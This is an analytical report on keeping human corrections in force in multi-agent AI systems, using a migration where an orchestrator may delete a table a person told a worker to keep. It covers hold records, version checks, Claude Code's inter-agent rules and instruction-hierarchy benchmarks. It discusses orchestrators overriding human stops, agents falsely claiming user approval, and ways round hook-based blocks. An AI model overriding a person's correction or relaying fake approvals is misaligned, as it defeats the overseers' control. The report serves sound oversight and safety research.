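The second condition concerns only what the human knows. Someone who can see only A's conversation could meet it and still stop the wrong task, although a person with sound judgement should do more good than harm over many cases. Showing the person the task list and its dependencies next to A's conversation would improve their decisions while still letting them correct A directly. A's obedience can't make up for bad decisions. Nayebi proves that an agent can satisfy the single-round conditions for corrigibility and still have a negative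 expected value for the human.

### Who may correct a worker

A person may also lack authority over the whole job. An engineer who looks after billing might have good reason to protect "customers" but no right to redesign the migration. This is mainly an argument against letting the engineer redirect A, since a new instruction can commit the company to work the engineer has no right to order. Permission to stop a task can reasonably be given to more people, just as many factories let anyone on the floor press an emergency stop but don't let everyone reprogram the machine.

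Wider permission still needs limits, because someone could stop workers maliciously or so often that the job never finishes. Hudson argues that developers must decide which channels can carry updates, who may use them and which updates those people may make. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a corrigible agent, which defers to legitimate authorities, from a submissive one, which follows any instruction, including malicious ones. If A reads "the user wants you to stop" in a file, it shouldn't treat the line as a direct correction. The software should identify the sender, and A's standing instructions should state what that person may change.

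The hardest objection involves two people who both have authority. Suppose a manager told the orchestrator to delete the "customers" table because the company has a legal duty to erase the old records by midnight. The billing engineer doesn't know this and tells A to keep it. When the orchestrator orders the deletion again, it is passing on the manager's decision, so the dispute is between two people rather than between a human and a machine.

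*Trustworthy Agentic AI* treats conflicts like this as partly a question of governance, because someone has to decide whose interests take precedence. Better training for A can't settle that question. The objection counts against stopping as well as redirecting, because keeping the table contradicts the manager as clearly as changing it would. Carey and Everitt's third condition also fails, because doing nothing is now harmful.

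Even so, if the engineer stops A at noon, the engineer and the manager have twelve hours to talk before the midnight deadline, and A can still delete the table afterwards. If A deletes it at noon, the engineer's objection comes too late. The stop should therefore take effect first, as long as someone tells the manager promptly. The case for stopping is much weaker at five minutes to midnight, but A can't judge that from a brief that doesn't mention the deadline.

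## The case for correcting the worker and updating the plan together

The billing engineer's stop at noon does little harm as long as the manager hears about it before midnight. The orchestrator must be informed much sooner, because it could send a replacement worker within seconds. This suggests a third view, which borrows from the other two. People may correct any worker, the correction takes effect immediately for that worker, and the same action updates the plan that all the agents share.

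A message to the orchestrator isn't enough to change the plan, because the orchestrator could miss it, treat it as unreliable, or lose it when a summary replaces its conversation history. The change has to go into a record outside every agent's context, and ordinary software has to check each order against that record.

### The procedure

Suppose the software keeps one numbered plan and stamps every order with the version that the orchestrator had last read. When a person corrects a worker, eight steps follow:

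1. The software checks that the message came from a person, and that this person may stop the task.
2. It pauses the affected action and lets the worker's other work continue.
3. It records a hold, which binds the orchestrator until an authorised human lifts it. The record names what the hold protects, which actions it forbids, who asked for it and why, and who may lift it.
4. It raises the plan's version number in the same database transaction as step 3, so that neither change can happen without the other.
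5. It rejects any order for an affected task that carries an older version number.
6. It notifies the orchestrator and quotes the person's exact words.
7. The orchestrator revises the tasks that depended on the forbidden action.
8. An authorised human lifts the hold once the reason for it has gone, which raises the version number again.

The first five steps are ordinary code and should take very little time. Steps 6 and 7 need a language model and may take minutes, but the "customers" table is safe in the meantime. It is safe even if A would rank the orchestrator's message above the person's, because the software rejects the orchestrator's contrary order before A reads it.

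A new version number shouldn't stop work that the correction doesn't affect. For each task *t*, the software can record the version *c*(*t*) at which that task last changed. It accepts an order with version *v* only if *v* ≥ *c*(*t*) and no hold forbids the action. Suppose a correction moves the plan from version 7 to version 8 and affects T2, T3 and T4. Because *c*(T1) is still 7, A can finish its copy under its old brief. Orders for the other three tasks must come from an orchestrator that has read version 8.

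The first step is harder than it looks because software can misidentify who sent a message. Anthropic's release notes for Claude Code list a bug, since fixed, that labeled messages a person typed while viewing a running worker as coming from the parent agent. A human correction would have looked like an order from the orchestrator, which can weaken the correction. Anthropic also fixed a bug that made Claude Code treat automatic messages from scheduled tasks and other software as keyboard input. Those messages could approve a pending action, lifting a hold that no human meant to lift.

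### The customers table, version by version

Here is the procedure applied to the migration, which starts at version 7:

| Event | Plan version | Hold on "customers" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The orchestrator sends A its brief | 7 | None | A starts the copy |
| The person tells A to keep "customers" | 8 | In force | The software forbids T2 and suspends T3 and T4 |
| The orchestrator, still on version 7, gives T2 to a new worker, D | 8 | In force | The software rejects the order and returns the hold, with its reason |
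| The orchestrator reads version 8 and revises T3 and T4 | 9 | In force | B switches the company's software to "customers_v2", and C tests that table |
| Billing moves to "customers_v2", and the engineer lifts the hold | 10 | Lifted | Both tables still exist |
| The orchestrator adds a new task, T5, to delete "customers" | 11 | None | A worker deletes the table |

Lifting the hold doesn't revive the old deletion order. Even if D's rejected order were still in a queue, it would carry version 7 and the software would reject it again. For the table to be deleted, the orchestrator has to make that decision again.

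The hold and the version check prevent different errors. The hold doesn't block reads of "customers", so on its own it would let C run the original T4 against the old table and report a false success. The version check stops that because the order for T4 dates from version 7. But an orchestrator that has read version 8 can write a new deletion order with the current version number, and only the hold blocks that order. It does so whether the orchestrator issued the order carelessly or in defiance of the correction, provided that the orchestrator can't edit the record.

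Results need version numbers too. If a One-Shot Orchestra worker labeled its result file "7", the orchestrator could detect that the file predated the correction.

### Why the hold must cover the table

A hold on worker A would be the easiest to build, since the software already knows which worker the person spoke to. It would also fail at the first replacement. A hold on T2 is better, but the orchestrator can reach the same result through a different task:

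| What the hold covers | The orchestrator gives T2 to D | The orchestrator creates a new task, "clear out old tables" | B moves the old table aside to free its name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker A | D deletes the table | The table goes | Billing breaks |
| Task T2 | Blocked | The table goes | Billing breaks |
| The table "customers" | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked, if the hold also forbids renaming |

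The last column shows that naming the table isn't quite enough, because billing needs it unchanged as well as undeleted. The hold should forbid deleting, renaming, emptying and restructuring "customers", but still allow people and programs to read it and update customers' details. It shouldn't cover the whole database, because then A couldn't finish the copy. Someone has to work out these limits, so the software could suggest them and ask the person to confirm, keeping the widest sensible hold in force until they answer.

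The hold also needs something to enforce it. Anthropic's subagent documentation for Claude Code gives an example of a hook, a script that runs before each command and can block it. This script blocks any command containing words such as DROP, ALTER or INSERT, and returns the reason to the worker. Anthropic presents it as a backstop for a worker already instructed only to read. It would stop a plain command to delete "customers", but it would be a poor hold. It would also block A's copy, which needs INSERT, and it would miss a deletion inside a prepared file, because a command such as "run migrate.sh" contains none of the listed words. The hook in the example also applies to only one type of worker, so other types wouldn't have it.

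A stronger safeguard is to remove the database permission to delete or alter "customers" from every account the agents use, which blocks the command no matter which agent sends it or how. Anthropic's agent-teams feature also offers a hook that runs when an agent creates a task and can refuse it. The hook could catch "clear out old tables" before a worker tries it, and if the hook misses it, the lack of permission still protects the table.

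### Fencing tokens

Step 5 adapts an established technique from distributed systems, in which programs on several machines share data. In *How to do distributed locking*, Kleppmann (2016) describes a program that takes a lock on a file, reads it, edits it and writes it back. The lock should prevent two programs from overwriting each other's changes, but he shows that this code is broken even if the lock service is perfect.

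Locks like this expire after a while, because otherwise a crashed program would block the others forever. This causes trouble when a program pauses while holding the lock. The lock expires, a second program takes it, and the first program then resumes its write with nothing in its memory to show that it has lost the lock.

The remedy is a fencing token. Third Bit's *Distributed Lock Manager* explains that this is a number that rises each time the lock service grants the lock. Every write carries its sender's token, and the storage rejects writes with old tokens. The documentation for Hazelcast's data software gives an example. Client 1 takes the lock with token 1, passes the token to the storage, and then freezes while its runtime clears memory. It stops sending the regular signals that keep the lock alive, so it loses the lock. Client 2 then takes the lock and passes its own token to the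 storage. When client 1 wakes up and tries to write, the storage rejects the write because token 1 is now old.

The storage has to check the token, because if Client 1 did it, Client 1 could pause again between the check and the write. etcd, an open-source data store, comes with a small demonstration of the problem and the fix, in which the storage program likewise validates the token on each request. According to the demonstration's notes, lock expiry depends on the clocks of both the lock service and its clients, so a lock can expire when it shouldn't.

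An orchestrator with a stale plan is in much the same position as client 1. The plan changed while it was busy elsewhere, and it sends an order that used to be right. The plan version acts as the token, which the database or the software in front of it should check.

The procedure differs from fencing tokens in two ways. First, in Hazelcast's example, the storage receives the newer token with client 2's request. After the correction, there may be no newer request, because nobody is supposed to touch the table. The first request to reach the database could be D's deletion with version 7, and the database would accept it if it had received no newer version. The check therefore has to read the current version from the shared record. Second, fencing tokens establish which claim is newer, which is all a lock needs, but the procedure also needs holds because the tokens don't establish which order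 is right.

### Testing the procedure on paper

The notification in step 6 may never arrive. Anthropic has fixed a bug in which Claude Code silently lost a message sent while the agent was working if the agent then reached its turn limit. If the notification is lost, the orchestrator stays on version 7, and the software rejects its next order for T2, T3 or T4. The rejection includes the hold and its reason, so it serves as a second notification. The table is safe, but the job could still stall if the orchestrator sends no order and waits for A. The software should therefore repeat the notification until the orchestrator acknowledges version 8.

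According to Anthropic, Claude Code's agent teams report a message as sent only after the software has written it to the recipient's mailbox file. That prevents some messages from being lost silently, but a message can sit in a mailbox without affecting the plan. A revised plan that cites version 8 is much better evidence than delivery that the orchestrator has taken the correction into account. The person needs similar evidence, so the software should say "hold recorded" only once the record exists.

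Suppose two people act at the same moment, both looking at version 7. One tells A to keep "customers". The other tells B, "If the old table is in the way, delete it yourself." The software has to handle the two messages one after the other. Claude Code already uses file locks to stop two team workers from claiming the same task, and a lock on the plan would likewise stop the software from handling two corrections at once.

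If the request to keep the table is processed first, the plan moves to version 8 with a hold on the table. B's instruction assumed version 7, so the software shows B the hold and asks them to reconsider. If B's instruction is processed first, it creates version 8, and the request to keep the table arrives with an old version number. Rejecting the request for that reason would be a serious mistake, because a request to stop should take effect whatever version the person was looking at. Only requests to do something new should need the current version. Under this rule, the table survives in either order, unless B has already deleted it, and the two people can sort out their disagreement. If both had asked for a hold, each hold would need to be lifted separately.

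A forgotten hold causes slower trouble. Billing moves to the new table in the spring, nobody lifts the hold, and a year later the company is still paying to keep two tables in sync. A review date is safer than an expiry date, because the software reminds a person about the hold but leaves it in force. Locks expire because a crashed program would otherwise block everyone, but an expired hold could let an agent delete billing's data while nobody is watching. The right to lift the hold should belong to a role, such as "whoever runs billing", because the engineer may have left the company by then. An agent can report that billing seems to have moved, but it shouldn't lift the hold on that basis.

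The procedure can't help if the deletion has already happened, and it can do little if the worker has already sent the command. In Claude Code's agent teams, for example, a worker that receives a shutdown request first finishes its current request or tool call. The table can also be lost when every component works correctly. Suppose the software checks A's deletion against the record and finds no hold, the person's hold takes effect a tenth of a second later, and the database then carries out the command. To prevent this, the database has to do the check and the deletion as one indivisible operation, so that the hold comes either before both or after both.

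If the hold arrives after the table has been deleted, the software must report that, because "Hold recorded" alone would be true but badly misleading. The hold is still useful once someone restores the table from a backup, because it stops the next worker from deleting the table again. It also gives the agents the reason for the hold, which Planarian's rollback notes can't provide because it can't be inferred from the database.

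### What Claude Code does when a person stops a worker

Claude Code has a rule that resembles a hold, although it applies to one worker. The rule appears in Anthropic's subagent documentation of 23 November 2026, which covers releases up to 2.1.314. The documentation describes intended behaviour and includes no tests of the rule.

A person can stop a worker by pressing "x" in the task list, or a developer's program can send a stop request. Claude Code then keeps the worker stopped by blocking messages to it from Claude, the orchestrator, and reports the cancellation. If Claude used a tool to stop the worker, this block doesn't apply. Once the stopped run has exited, a message from Claude resumes the worker, as it would one that had finished normally.

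The restriction therefore depends on who stopped the worker, so the software has to record that correctly. Anthropic has fixed a bug in which notifications misidentified who had stopped a worker, although it is unclear from the release notes whether the error affected which workers could resume.

The person can lift the restriction by typing into the worker's transcript while its row is still in the agent panel, where a stopped worker stays for 30 seconds. According to the documentation, a message from Claude can automatically resume the worker again "after that". The phrase most naturally means after the person has resumed the worker, so the restriction would prevent Claude's messages from resuming that worker until the person had done so. But it could also mean after the row has disappeared, and then the restriction would last only 30 seconds. A developer who relies on the restriction should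 test which reading is right.

The documentation doesn't cover two of the cases that matter most here. Each new call for a worker creates a new instance, according to the documentation, but it doesn't specify whether a replacement for a stopped worker is restricted. It also describes no lasting restriction when a person redirects a worker without stopping it, as in the customers example. Nobody should therefore count on the stop to protect "customers" from D, though other things might prevent the deletion. Claude might decide against a replacement once it's told that someone cancelled A, or a permission rule might block the deletion.

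In the version of 24 October 2026, Anthropic says that if Claude messages a team worker that ran inside the main terminal and is no longer running, Claude Code brings it back, restores any saved conversation and gives it the message as its next prompt. Anthropic states no exception for a team worker that a person stopped with "x", though one may exist. For ordinary workers, Anthropic does describe protection against the orchestrator overriding a person's stop.

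The team documentation has one rule whose effect extends beyond a single worker. If a person denies a team worker permission for an action, that worker can't get round the refusal by passing the action to another team worker. This is closer to a hold on the action itself, but the rule restricts what the refused worker may do. Anthropic doesn't say what happens if the lead independently assigns the same action to another worker.

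Claude Code also has a check that works a little like a fencing token. An orchestrator can address a worker by name, and a replacement may take over its predecessor's name. Claude Code now blocks a message if a newer agent has taken the name since the orchestrator last used it in that conversation, and it reports which agent the name now reaches. Anthropic's release notes list this as a fix, because such messages previously went to the wrong agent without warning. The check doesn't detect whether the order itself is outdated, so the orchestrator can still send the same order to the right agent.

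Another fix shows why the record must be kept outside the worker. Anthropic reports that when a background session stalled and the software respawned it, the session used to rerun a turn that a person had already cancelled with Escape.

### Letting people see and edit the plan

The procedure is demanding for the person in the customers example, who was looking at one worker's conversation and now has to set the limits of a hold and understand how it affects T3 and T4. *OrchVis* (Zhou, 2025) describes an interface that would help the person understand those effects.

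OrchVis separates goals, which are states the user wants, from tasks, which are steps toward them. The user describes a job in ordinary language, and the system turns it into a hierarchy of goals with conditions that software can check. The user can edit the goals before work begins. While the agents work, the display shows progress toward each goal and hides the detailed steps unless the user asks for them.

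If the results conflict, a panel opens with the goals above and the agents' tasks below. In Zhou's example, an outbound flight clashes with an evening show. The panel highlights the two goals and shows suggested repairs with their predicted effects on progress, risk and cost. Meanwhile, the orchestrator pauses only the affected branches of the plan. If the user accepts a repair, the plan changes and work resumes. Otherwise, the system replans the part in conflict.

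For the migration, the panel could show T2 in red, T3 and T4 waiting behind it, and two or three ways to finish the job with both tables in place. This would let a person check step 7. But OrchVis wouldn't have found the problem, because it compares results with the conditions it already has, and nobody had told it that billing reads "customers". The person would still need to notice the deletion and add the condition.

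The condition would also have to be strict. OrchVis gives each goal a simple verdict of achieved or not achieved and a score:

*S* = (hard conditions met ÷ all hard conditions) + *λ* × (soft conditions met ÷ all soft conditions)

Here *λ* sets how much the soft conditions count. Suppose the migration has four hard conditions, one of which is "keep 'customers'", and *λ* is 0.5. A plan that deletes the table but meets every other condition, hard and soft, scores 0.75 + 0.5 = 1.25. A plan that keeps the table and meets all the hard conditions but no soft ones scores 1. Zhou doesn't propose choosing plans by this score, and nobody should when a hold is in force, because a hold has to rule out any plan that violates it, however high that plan scores.

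Zhou might not welcome direct corrections. The paper argues that people should supervise at a strategic level through an orchestrator, partly because the effort of directing *k* groups of agents by hand grows at least in proportion to *k*. That is a good reason not to make people manage every worker, but a weaker reason to rule out an occasional correction from someone who has spotted a mistake. Zhou leaves benchmark tests and user studies to future work, so there is no evidence yet that people supervise agents better with OrchVis.

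### The collision at Überlingen

Aviation has had to deal with contrary orders from a controller who didn't know about a more urgent instruction. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo plane were approaching each other over southern Germany at the same altitude. Both had TCAS, a device that tracks nearby aircraft and tells the pilots to climb or descend if a collision is likely. The two devices coordinate, so that one crew gets "climb" and the other "descend". The German accident investigation bureau set out what happened next in BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004):

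- At 21:34:49, the air traffic controller in Zurich noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev to descend.
- At 21:34:56, TCAS told the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew obeyed. In the Tupolev, the copilot pointed out the instruction to climb, and the captain replied that the controller was guiding them down.
- At 21:35:03, the controller, who had no information about either alert, repeated the order to descend.
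- At 21:35:19, the Boeing's crew reported a "TCAS descent". The controller didn't take it in, because the two pilots had spoken at once and another plane was calling on a different frequency.
- At 21:35:32, the planes collided.

All 71 people on board died. According to FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, 69 of them were on the Tupolev.

The BFU concluded that the controller's order would still have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted. The TCAS instructions would normally have prevented it too. Together they were dangerous, because the Tupolev followed the controller and the Boeing followed TCAS. The controller saw the Tupolev begin to descend, assumed the problem was solved and turned to a third plane. An orchestrator that sees T2 marked complete can make the same kind of mistake.

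A similar conflict occurred in January 2001, when two Japanese airliners with 677 people on board came within 35 feet of each other after a trainee controller gave one of them an instruction that conflicted with TCAS, according to Albright's *case study dhl 611 & bashkirskie avialinii 2937*. The BFU reports that, at the time of the Überlingen collision, a technical annex from ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, already warned against manoeuvring in the opposite direction to an alert, but ICAO's operating procedures left the choice to the pilot's "best judgement". Albright writes, less precisely, that ICAO's rules were silent on such conflicts. The BFU also reports that the Tupolev's manual called the controller's instructions the most important tool for avoiding collisions, although elsewhere it prohibited manoeuvres against an alert.

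ICAO also had a rule for controllers before the accident. Once a pilot reported a manoeuvre in response to TCAS, the controller was not to try to change the plane's path until the pilot reported returning to the earlier instructions. The rule was sound, but it took effect only when the controller received the report. At Überlingen the report came 23 seconds after the alert, and the controller missed it.

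In October 2002, the BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow TCAS alerts regardless of what a controller says before, during or after them, unless doing so would be too dangerous. In 2004 it added that pilots should never manoeuvre opposite to an alert, and that ICAO should develop a way to send alerts to controllers automatically. ICAO's procedures now require pilots to follow the alert even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, and to report the alert as soon as their workload allows. The controller then does not try to change the plane's path until the pilot reports that the conflict is over.

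As in the procedure for agents, the local instruction takes effect first, the report follows, and central orders on that one matter are suspended for a time. Überlingen also shows why the local instruction can't depend on the report. If the Tupolev's crew had followed TCAS, the lost report would probably not have mattered. Similarly, a hold in the database protects "customers" even if the report never reaches the orchestrator.

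At Überlingen, however, the uninformed controller was a person and the local instruction came from a machine, so the accident isn't evidence that people should overrule machines. If anything, the rule that followed makes people defer to a device. TCAS has priority because it has fresh information about an immediate danger, there is no time to consult anyone, and it has already coordinated with the other aircraft. The person who corrects A has authority and fresh information about billing, but hasn't coordinated with B or C. Updating the plan provides that coordination.

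The exceptions also end differently. TCAS announces "clear of conflict" within a minute or so, and the pilots return to their earlier instructions. The customers database has no signal to show when billing no longer needs the table, so a person has to lift the hold.

The Boeing's crew followed the right instruction, which took them into the path of a crew following a different one. Protection that covers only some of the agents can fail in a similar way. If A's software checks for holds and D's doesn't, the person sees "hold recorded" and stops watching, and D then deletes the table.

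## How models rank a human correction against an orchestrator's order

If no hold protects "customers", whether the table is deleted depends on the models' judgement. A's context contains "don't delete 'customers'" from the person, followed by "delete 'customers'" from the orchestrator. Developers publish general rules for conflicts like this, and researchers have started to measure how well models follow them.

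### OpenAI's chain of command and Anthropic's principals

OpenAI's *Model Spec* is a public document that sets out how OpenAI wants its models to behave. The version of 27 October 2025 includes a "chain of command", which governs how a model should prioritise and reconcile instructions. These can come from OpenAI, developers and users, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026). *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists five levels of authority in a 2024 version of the spec: root, system, developer, user and guideline. Software attaches a role label to each message to show the model who is speaking.

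A ranking of roles helps A only once somebody has decided which role the orchestrator has. If the software delivers the orchestrator's messages as developer messages and the person's correction as a user message, the orchestrator outranks the person, and A should delete the table according to that ranking. If both arrive as user messages, neither outranks the other. A programmer choosing how to format a brief could therefore decide by accident whether the orchestrator outranks the person.

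OpenAI has since rewritten the document. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), a third-party copy of OpenAI's announcements, describes a revision of 29 October 2026 that organises the guidance around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI also added guidance on oversight and revised its guidance on side effects. In spirit, the revision favours the person who spoke to A. But the orchestrator's plan also came from a human request, so A can't determine from faithfulness to human intent alone which human's intent to follow, or whether the orchestrator has understood it.

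*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes at length the values and behaviour Anthropic wants from its Claude models, and Anthropic uses it in training. The document calls the parties that Claude works for "principals" and names three: Anthropic itself, the operators who build products on its models, and the end users.

An orchestrator's place on that list could depend on its role. It gives A a task, as an operator or a user would, so it gets similar authority. Alternatively, its authority could be delegated by the human who set the job. The two approaches give the same result until a human contradicts the orchestrator. Under the first, A then has two principals who disagree. Under the second, an authorised human can withdraw some of the orchestrator's authority, so it no longer has the authority to order A to delete "customers". The second approach fits the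 customers example better, although it doesn't help when two humans disagree, like the manager and the billing engineer.

### Claude Code's rules for messages between agents

Anthropic gives more specific rules for Claude Code in its documentation of 23 November 2026. Orders from the agent that launched a worker are normal task direction, as mentioned earlier, but the worker acts on them within its own permission settings. Two limits apply to every agent's messages:

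- No agent's message counts as the user's approval when a permission request is waiting.
- No agent's message can change a worker's permission settings, its configuration or the project's shared instruction files.

Only the permission system or the user's own messages can grant approval.

Claude Code's experimental agent teams have similar rules. When one agent messages another, Claude Code tells the recipient that the message came from another Claude session and not from the user. In "auto mode", a classifier takes over many permission decisions and treats relayed claims of approval as untrusted. It also reviews each message between agents and can block it before delivery. This review could in principle stop an order that contradicts a human correction, but Anthropic doesn't describe the classifier comparing orders with what a human has already told the recipient.

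The lead's requests aren't always final, either. A team worker that receives a shutdown request from the lead can reject it and explain why.

Claude Code can also pass messages between sessions that a user started separately. According to Anthropic's *Message your other Claude Code sessions* (version of 22 September 2026), such a message can't approve anything, and a command inside it arrives as plain text and doesn't run. Anthropic also instructs Claude never to ask another session for an action that its own session has denied or blocked, but to take the matter back to the user.

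These rules have a practical weakness, because approvals can spread further than corrections. If B asks to run a database command and the person allows it for the rest of the session, Claude Code applies that approval to every agent in the session, including the orchestrator. If the person presses Escape instead, Claude Code denies only that one attempt, and the worker carries on. One careless approval for B could therefore remove the permission request that would have protected "customers" from A. In an agent team whose lead skips all permission checks, the workers skip them as well.

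### What the rules leave undecided

Here is how Anthropic's two limits apply to four messages that the orchestrator might send to A after the correction:

| Message from the orchestrator | What the rules decide |
|---|---|
| "Delete 'customers'", when A needs permission | The order can't supply the permission |
| "Delete 'customers'", when A already has permission | Nothing: the order is normal task direction |
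| "The user has now approved the deletion" | The claim can't answer a permission request, but the rules don't mention whether it cancels an earlier correction |
| "Take the rule about 'customers' out of the instruction file" | The message can't change the file |

The second row is the customers example. The limits stop an agent from giving approval on a human's behalf. But here the person told A "no" in an ordinary message, and the documentation doesn't specify whether a later order from the orchestrator can reverse that.

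There is a good argument that an orchestrator can't overrule a human's correction. If it cancels a human's objection to a deletion, the result is the same as if it had approved the deletion on the human's behalf. Anthropic forbids that kind of approval, so it would be odd to allow the cancellation.

The argument against always ranking the human's message above the orchestrator's order is that people say many things to a worker that they don't mean to last. If the person had typed "hang on a second" and then gone back to the orchestrator's conversation, A would be wrong to refuse every later order. The person may also have changed their mind and told the orchestrator, in which case a worker that followed the older message would go against what the person now wants.

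A worker agent can handle most of these conflicts by asking the person before any deletion that a human has objected to, and by treating vaguer remarks as temporary. This rule is based on how much harm a mistake would do, and a model would have to apply it without being told to. The benchmarks test the simpler skill of following an explicitly stated ranking.

### Twelve levels of authority

Zhang and colleagues argue that a handful of roles is too few for agents. A coding agent may get instructions from its developer, several configuration files, tool descriptions, other agents and several people in a group chat. They propose labeling each instruction with a number and explaining in the prompt that when instructions conflict, the one with the lower number takes priority, or the later one if the numbers are the same.

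If the software gave the person and the orchestrator the same number, the orchestrator's order to delete the "customers" table would win because ties go to the later instruction. The software therefore has to give human corrections a higher-priority number. Zhang and colleagues assume that the software, not the user, assigns each number based on the instruction's source.

Their benchmark, ManyIH-Bench, has 853 tasks in two parts:

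- The 427 coding tasks combine a short Python problem with 12 instructions about style, such as how to indent or name variables. The instructions fall into four groups, and only those in the same group can conflict. Each has its own random level of authority, which gives 12 levels, and the order in the prompt gives no clue to the ranking. On average there are 9.8 conflicts and 6 instructions that the model should follow.
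- The 426 other tasks come from an existing collection of prompts for 46 real agents. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new instructions that contradicted some of the originals, then checked them for accidental conflicts, and people reviewed the results. These tasks have up to seven levels and an average of 12.8 instructions to follow and 6.6 to ignore.

For example, a level 3 instruction might specify two-space indentation and a level 7 instruction might specify tabs. The model should use two spaces, even if the level 7 instruction comes later.

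Zhang and colleagues tested open models and leading commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The leading models completed about 40% of the tasks, and none reached 50%. Accuracy fell as the number of levels rose. Changing only the format of the labels lowered the accuracy of GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 by more than 8%. Changing the exact numbers also affected the models' results, even when the ranking stayed the same.

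A should obey the person much more than 40% of the time, because its conflict over the deletion involves only two instructions. A model passes a task only if it follows every instruction it should, and in the coding tasks its program must also work. If a model followed each of six instructions with a probability of 86%, independently of the others, it would get all six right in 0.86⁶, or about 40%, of tasks. With 13 instructions, 93% each would give about the same result. Even a 10% failure rate would be alarming for A, though, because nobody can undo the deletion.

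For the customers example, the sensitivity to format is more worrying than the headline figure. If a developer tests a worker, finds that it ranks people above orchestrators, and then changes how the software labels messages, the test result might no longer hold.

The benchmark puts all the conflicting instructions in one message, so the model sees them together before it acts, whereas A had already obeyed the person's correction when it received the contrary order. The benchmark's conflicts are also mild and plainly stated, and nobody presses the model to change its answer.

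### Several people with different authority

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, studied something closer to a conflict between people. Their benchmark, Muses-Bench, gives a model several simulated users, each with a job and an authority level from 1 to 10. They tested 26 models on three kinds of task.

In the first kind, a chief executive might order a halt to the development of a new model while an engineer asks to continue. The assistant receives all the requests at once and lists which it accepts and which it refuses. The correct list is based on the users' authority and the organisation's overall aims. Yang and colleagues then check whether the assistant carries out the accepted requests properly.

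They score the list with a measure called *F*<sub>1</sub>:

*F*<sub>1</sub> = 2 × (correctly accepted requests) ÷ (all accepted requests + all requests it should have accepted)

Suppose A should accept three instructions: finish the copy, keep "customers" and report the number of rows. If it accepts all three but also accepts the deletion, it scores 2 × 3 ÷ (4 + 3), or 0.86 out of 1, even though the table is lost. An average over many requests is a reasonable way to compare models, but for a worker with access to a live database, the developer needs to know how often the model accepts the one request it must refuse.

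Yang and colleagues found that the models did substantially worse when users' requests conflicted, and that leading models often failed to keep their priorities stable. They suggest one cause is that training data normally has a single "user" role, so the software has to fit several people into it by writing their names in the text. They therefore tried three ways of attributing requests, including explicit tags and a name followed by a colon. In the customers example, A has a similar problem if messages from the person and the orchestrator arrive through the same role.

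The other two tasks are relevant to later stages of a job. In the second, the model guards confidential information, such as salaries, and some users lie about having permission to see it. Models leaked more as the conversation went on, which suggests that a model that refuses at first can later give in. The users' lies resemble an orchestrator telling A that "the user has approved the deletion". In the third, the model arranges a meeting by asking people when they are free. Some models failed to ask for missing information or settled on a time too early. An orchestrator might similarly carry on without asking why A left the table in place.

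These are analogies, because keeping a salary secret is a different skill from keeping a promise not to delete something. A model could be good at one and bad at the other.

Both benchmarks date from April 2026, and newer models have been released since. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, according to Releasebot. Newer models may well rank instructions better, so the scores are best read as evidence that this kind of conflict was hard for good models in early 2026, not as estimates of how today's models behave.

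### Obedience, persistence and the orchestrator's response

Whether "customers" survives depends on three things that the benchmarks don't separate. A has to obey the person at first. It then has to keep refusing when the orchestrator contradicts the person. And no other agent may delete the table after A has refused. The overall chance is the product of the three, if each is the chance of success given that the earlier ones succeeded:

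P(table survives) = P(A obeys) × P(A keeps refusing) × P(no other agent deletes it)

With invented values of 98%, 95% and 60%, the table survives in 56% of cases. If A were perfectly obedient and persistent, the table would still survive in only 60%. With A unchanged, raising the chance that no other agent deletes the table from 60% to 95% would increase survival to 88%. A worker can therefore score very well when tested alone, even if the full system loses the table in 44% of cases.

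The most relevant evidence on whether a worker first obeys the human is Yang and colleagues' first task, where the model chooses among requests in a single turn. Hudson's shutdown test, described earlier, also measured whether a model accepts human control, but each model worked alone. Neither benchmark directly measures whether the worker keeps obeying, because the contrary order would have to arrive after the model had already obeyed. The simulated security incident, in which an analyst agent objected and its lead refused to change course, is evidence of how an orchestrator might respond, but it is a single case and the objection came from an agent, not a human.

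Neither benchmark tests the full situation, and neither do the studies of failed agent teams by Cemri and by Shekkizhar and colleagues. A full test would have to let a human correct a running worker, let the orchestrator respond, and then track every agent until the job ends.

Two smaller tests would be a cheap start. In the first, a script plays the orchestrator and sends A up to 20 contrary orders after the correction. For each order *k*, the researchers calculate

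*h*<sub>*k*</sub> = runs in which A gives in at order *k* ÷ runs in which A was still refusing before order *k*

If *h*<sub>*k*</sub> falls from one order to the next, retries are less dangerous than they look. If it rises, a limit of two or three retries would help a lot. Some orders should just repeat the instruction, and others should falsely claim the user's approval. In some runs, the person should really withdraw the correction. A should delete the table only in those runs.

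In the second test, a script plays A and a real model plays the orchestrator. The script reports "copied, not deleted" to some orchestrators and adds the person's reason for others. A third group gets the person's exact words in a message that the software marks as human. The researchers record whether the orchestrator retries, respawns the worker, asks the person or revises the plan. If orchestrators in the third group order the table deleted, that would be evidence of defiance.

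### An experiment on the whole system

The full experiment would use real models for the orchestrator and all the workers, with a test copy of the database. It would vary three things: the route of the correction, what the orchestrator learns, and the type of correction. Some combinations make no sense, since an orchestrator that receives the correction first doesn't need a notification. That leaves six conditions:

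| Where the correction goes | What the orchestrator learns |
|---|---|
| To A | Nothing, unless A chooses to mention it |
| To A | A's own account, which A's instructions require |
| To A | The person's exact words, which the software marks as human |
| To A, with a hold on the table | Only what a rejected order returns |
| To A, with a hold on the table | The person's exact words, as soon as the hold exists |
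| To the orchestrator | The person's message |

The first three rows use the same route, so comparing them shows how much notification matters. The third and last rows both give the orchestrator the person's words, so a difference between them comes from the route. Comparing the third and fifth rows shows what the hold adds when the orchestrator already knows what the person said.

Each condition would need three types of correction: a bare "Stop", a prohibition with a reason ("Don't delete 'customers', because billing still reads it"), and an alternative for A ("Instead of deleting 'customers', make it read-only"). The deletion is wrong in all three cases, so the researchers can count the same error throughout, but only the second correction tells the orchestrator why.

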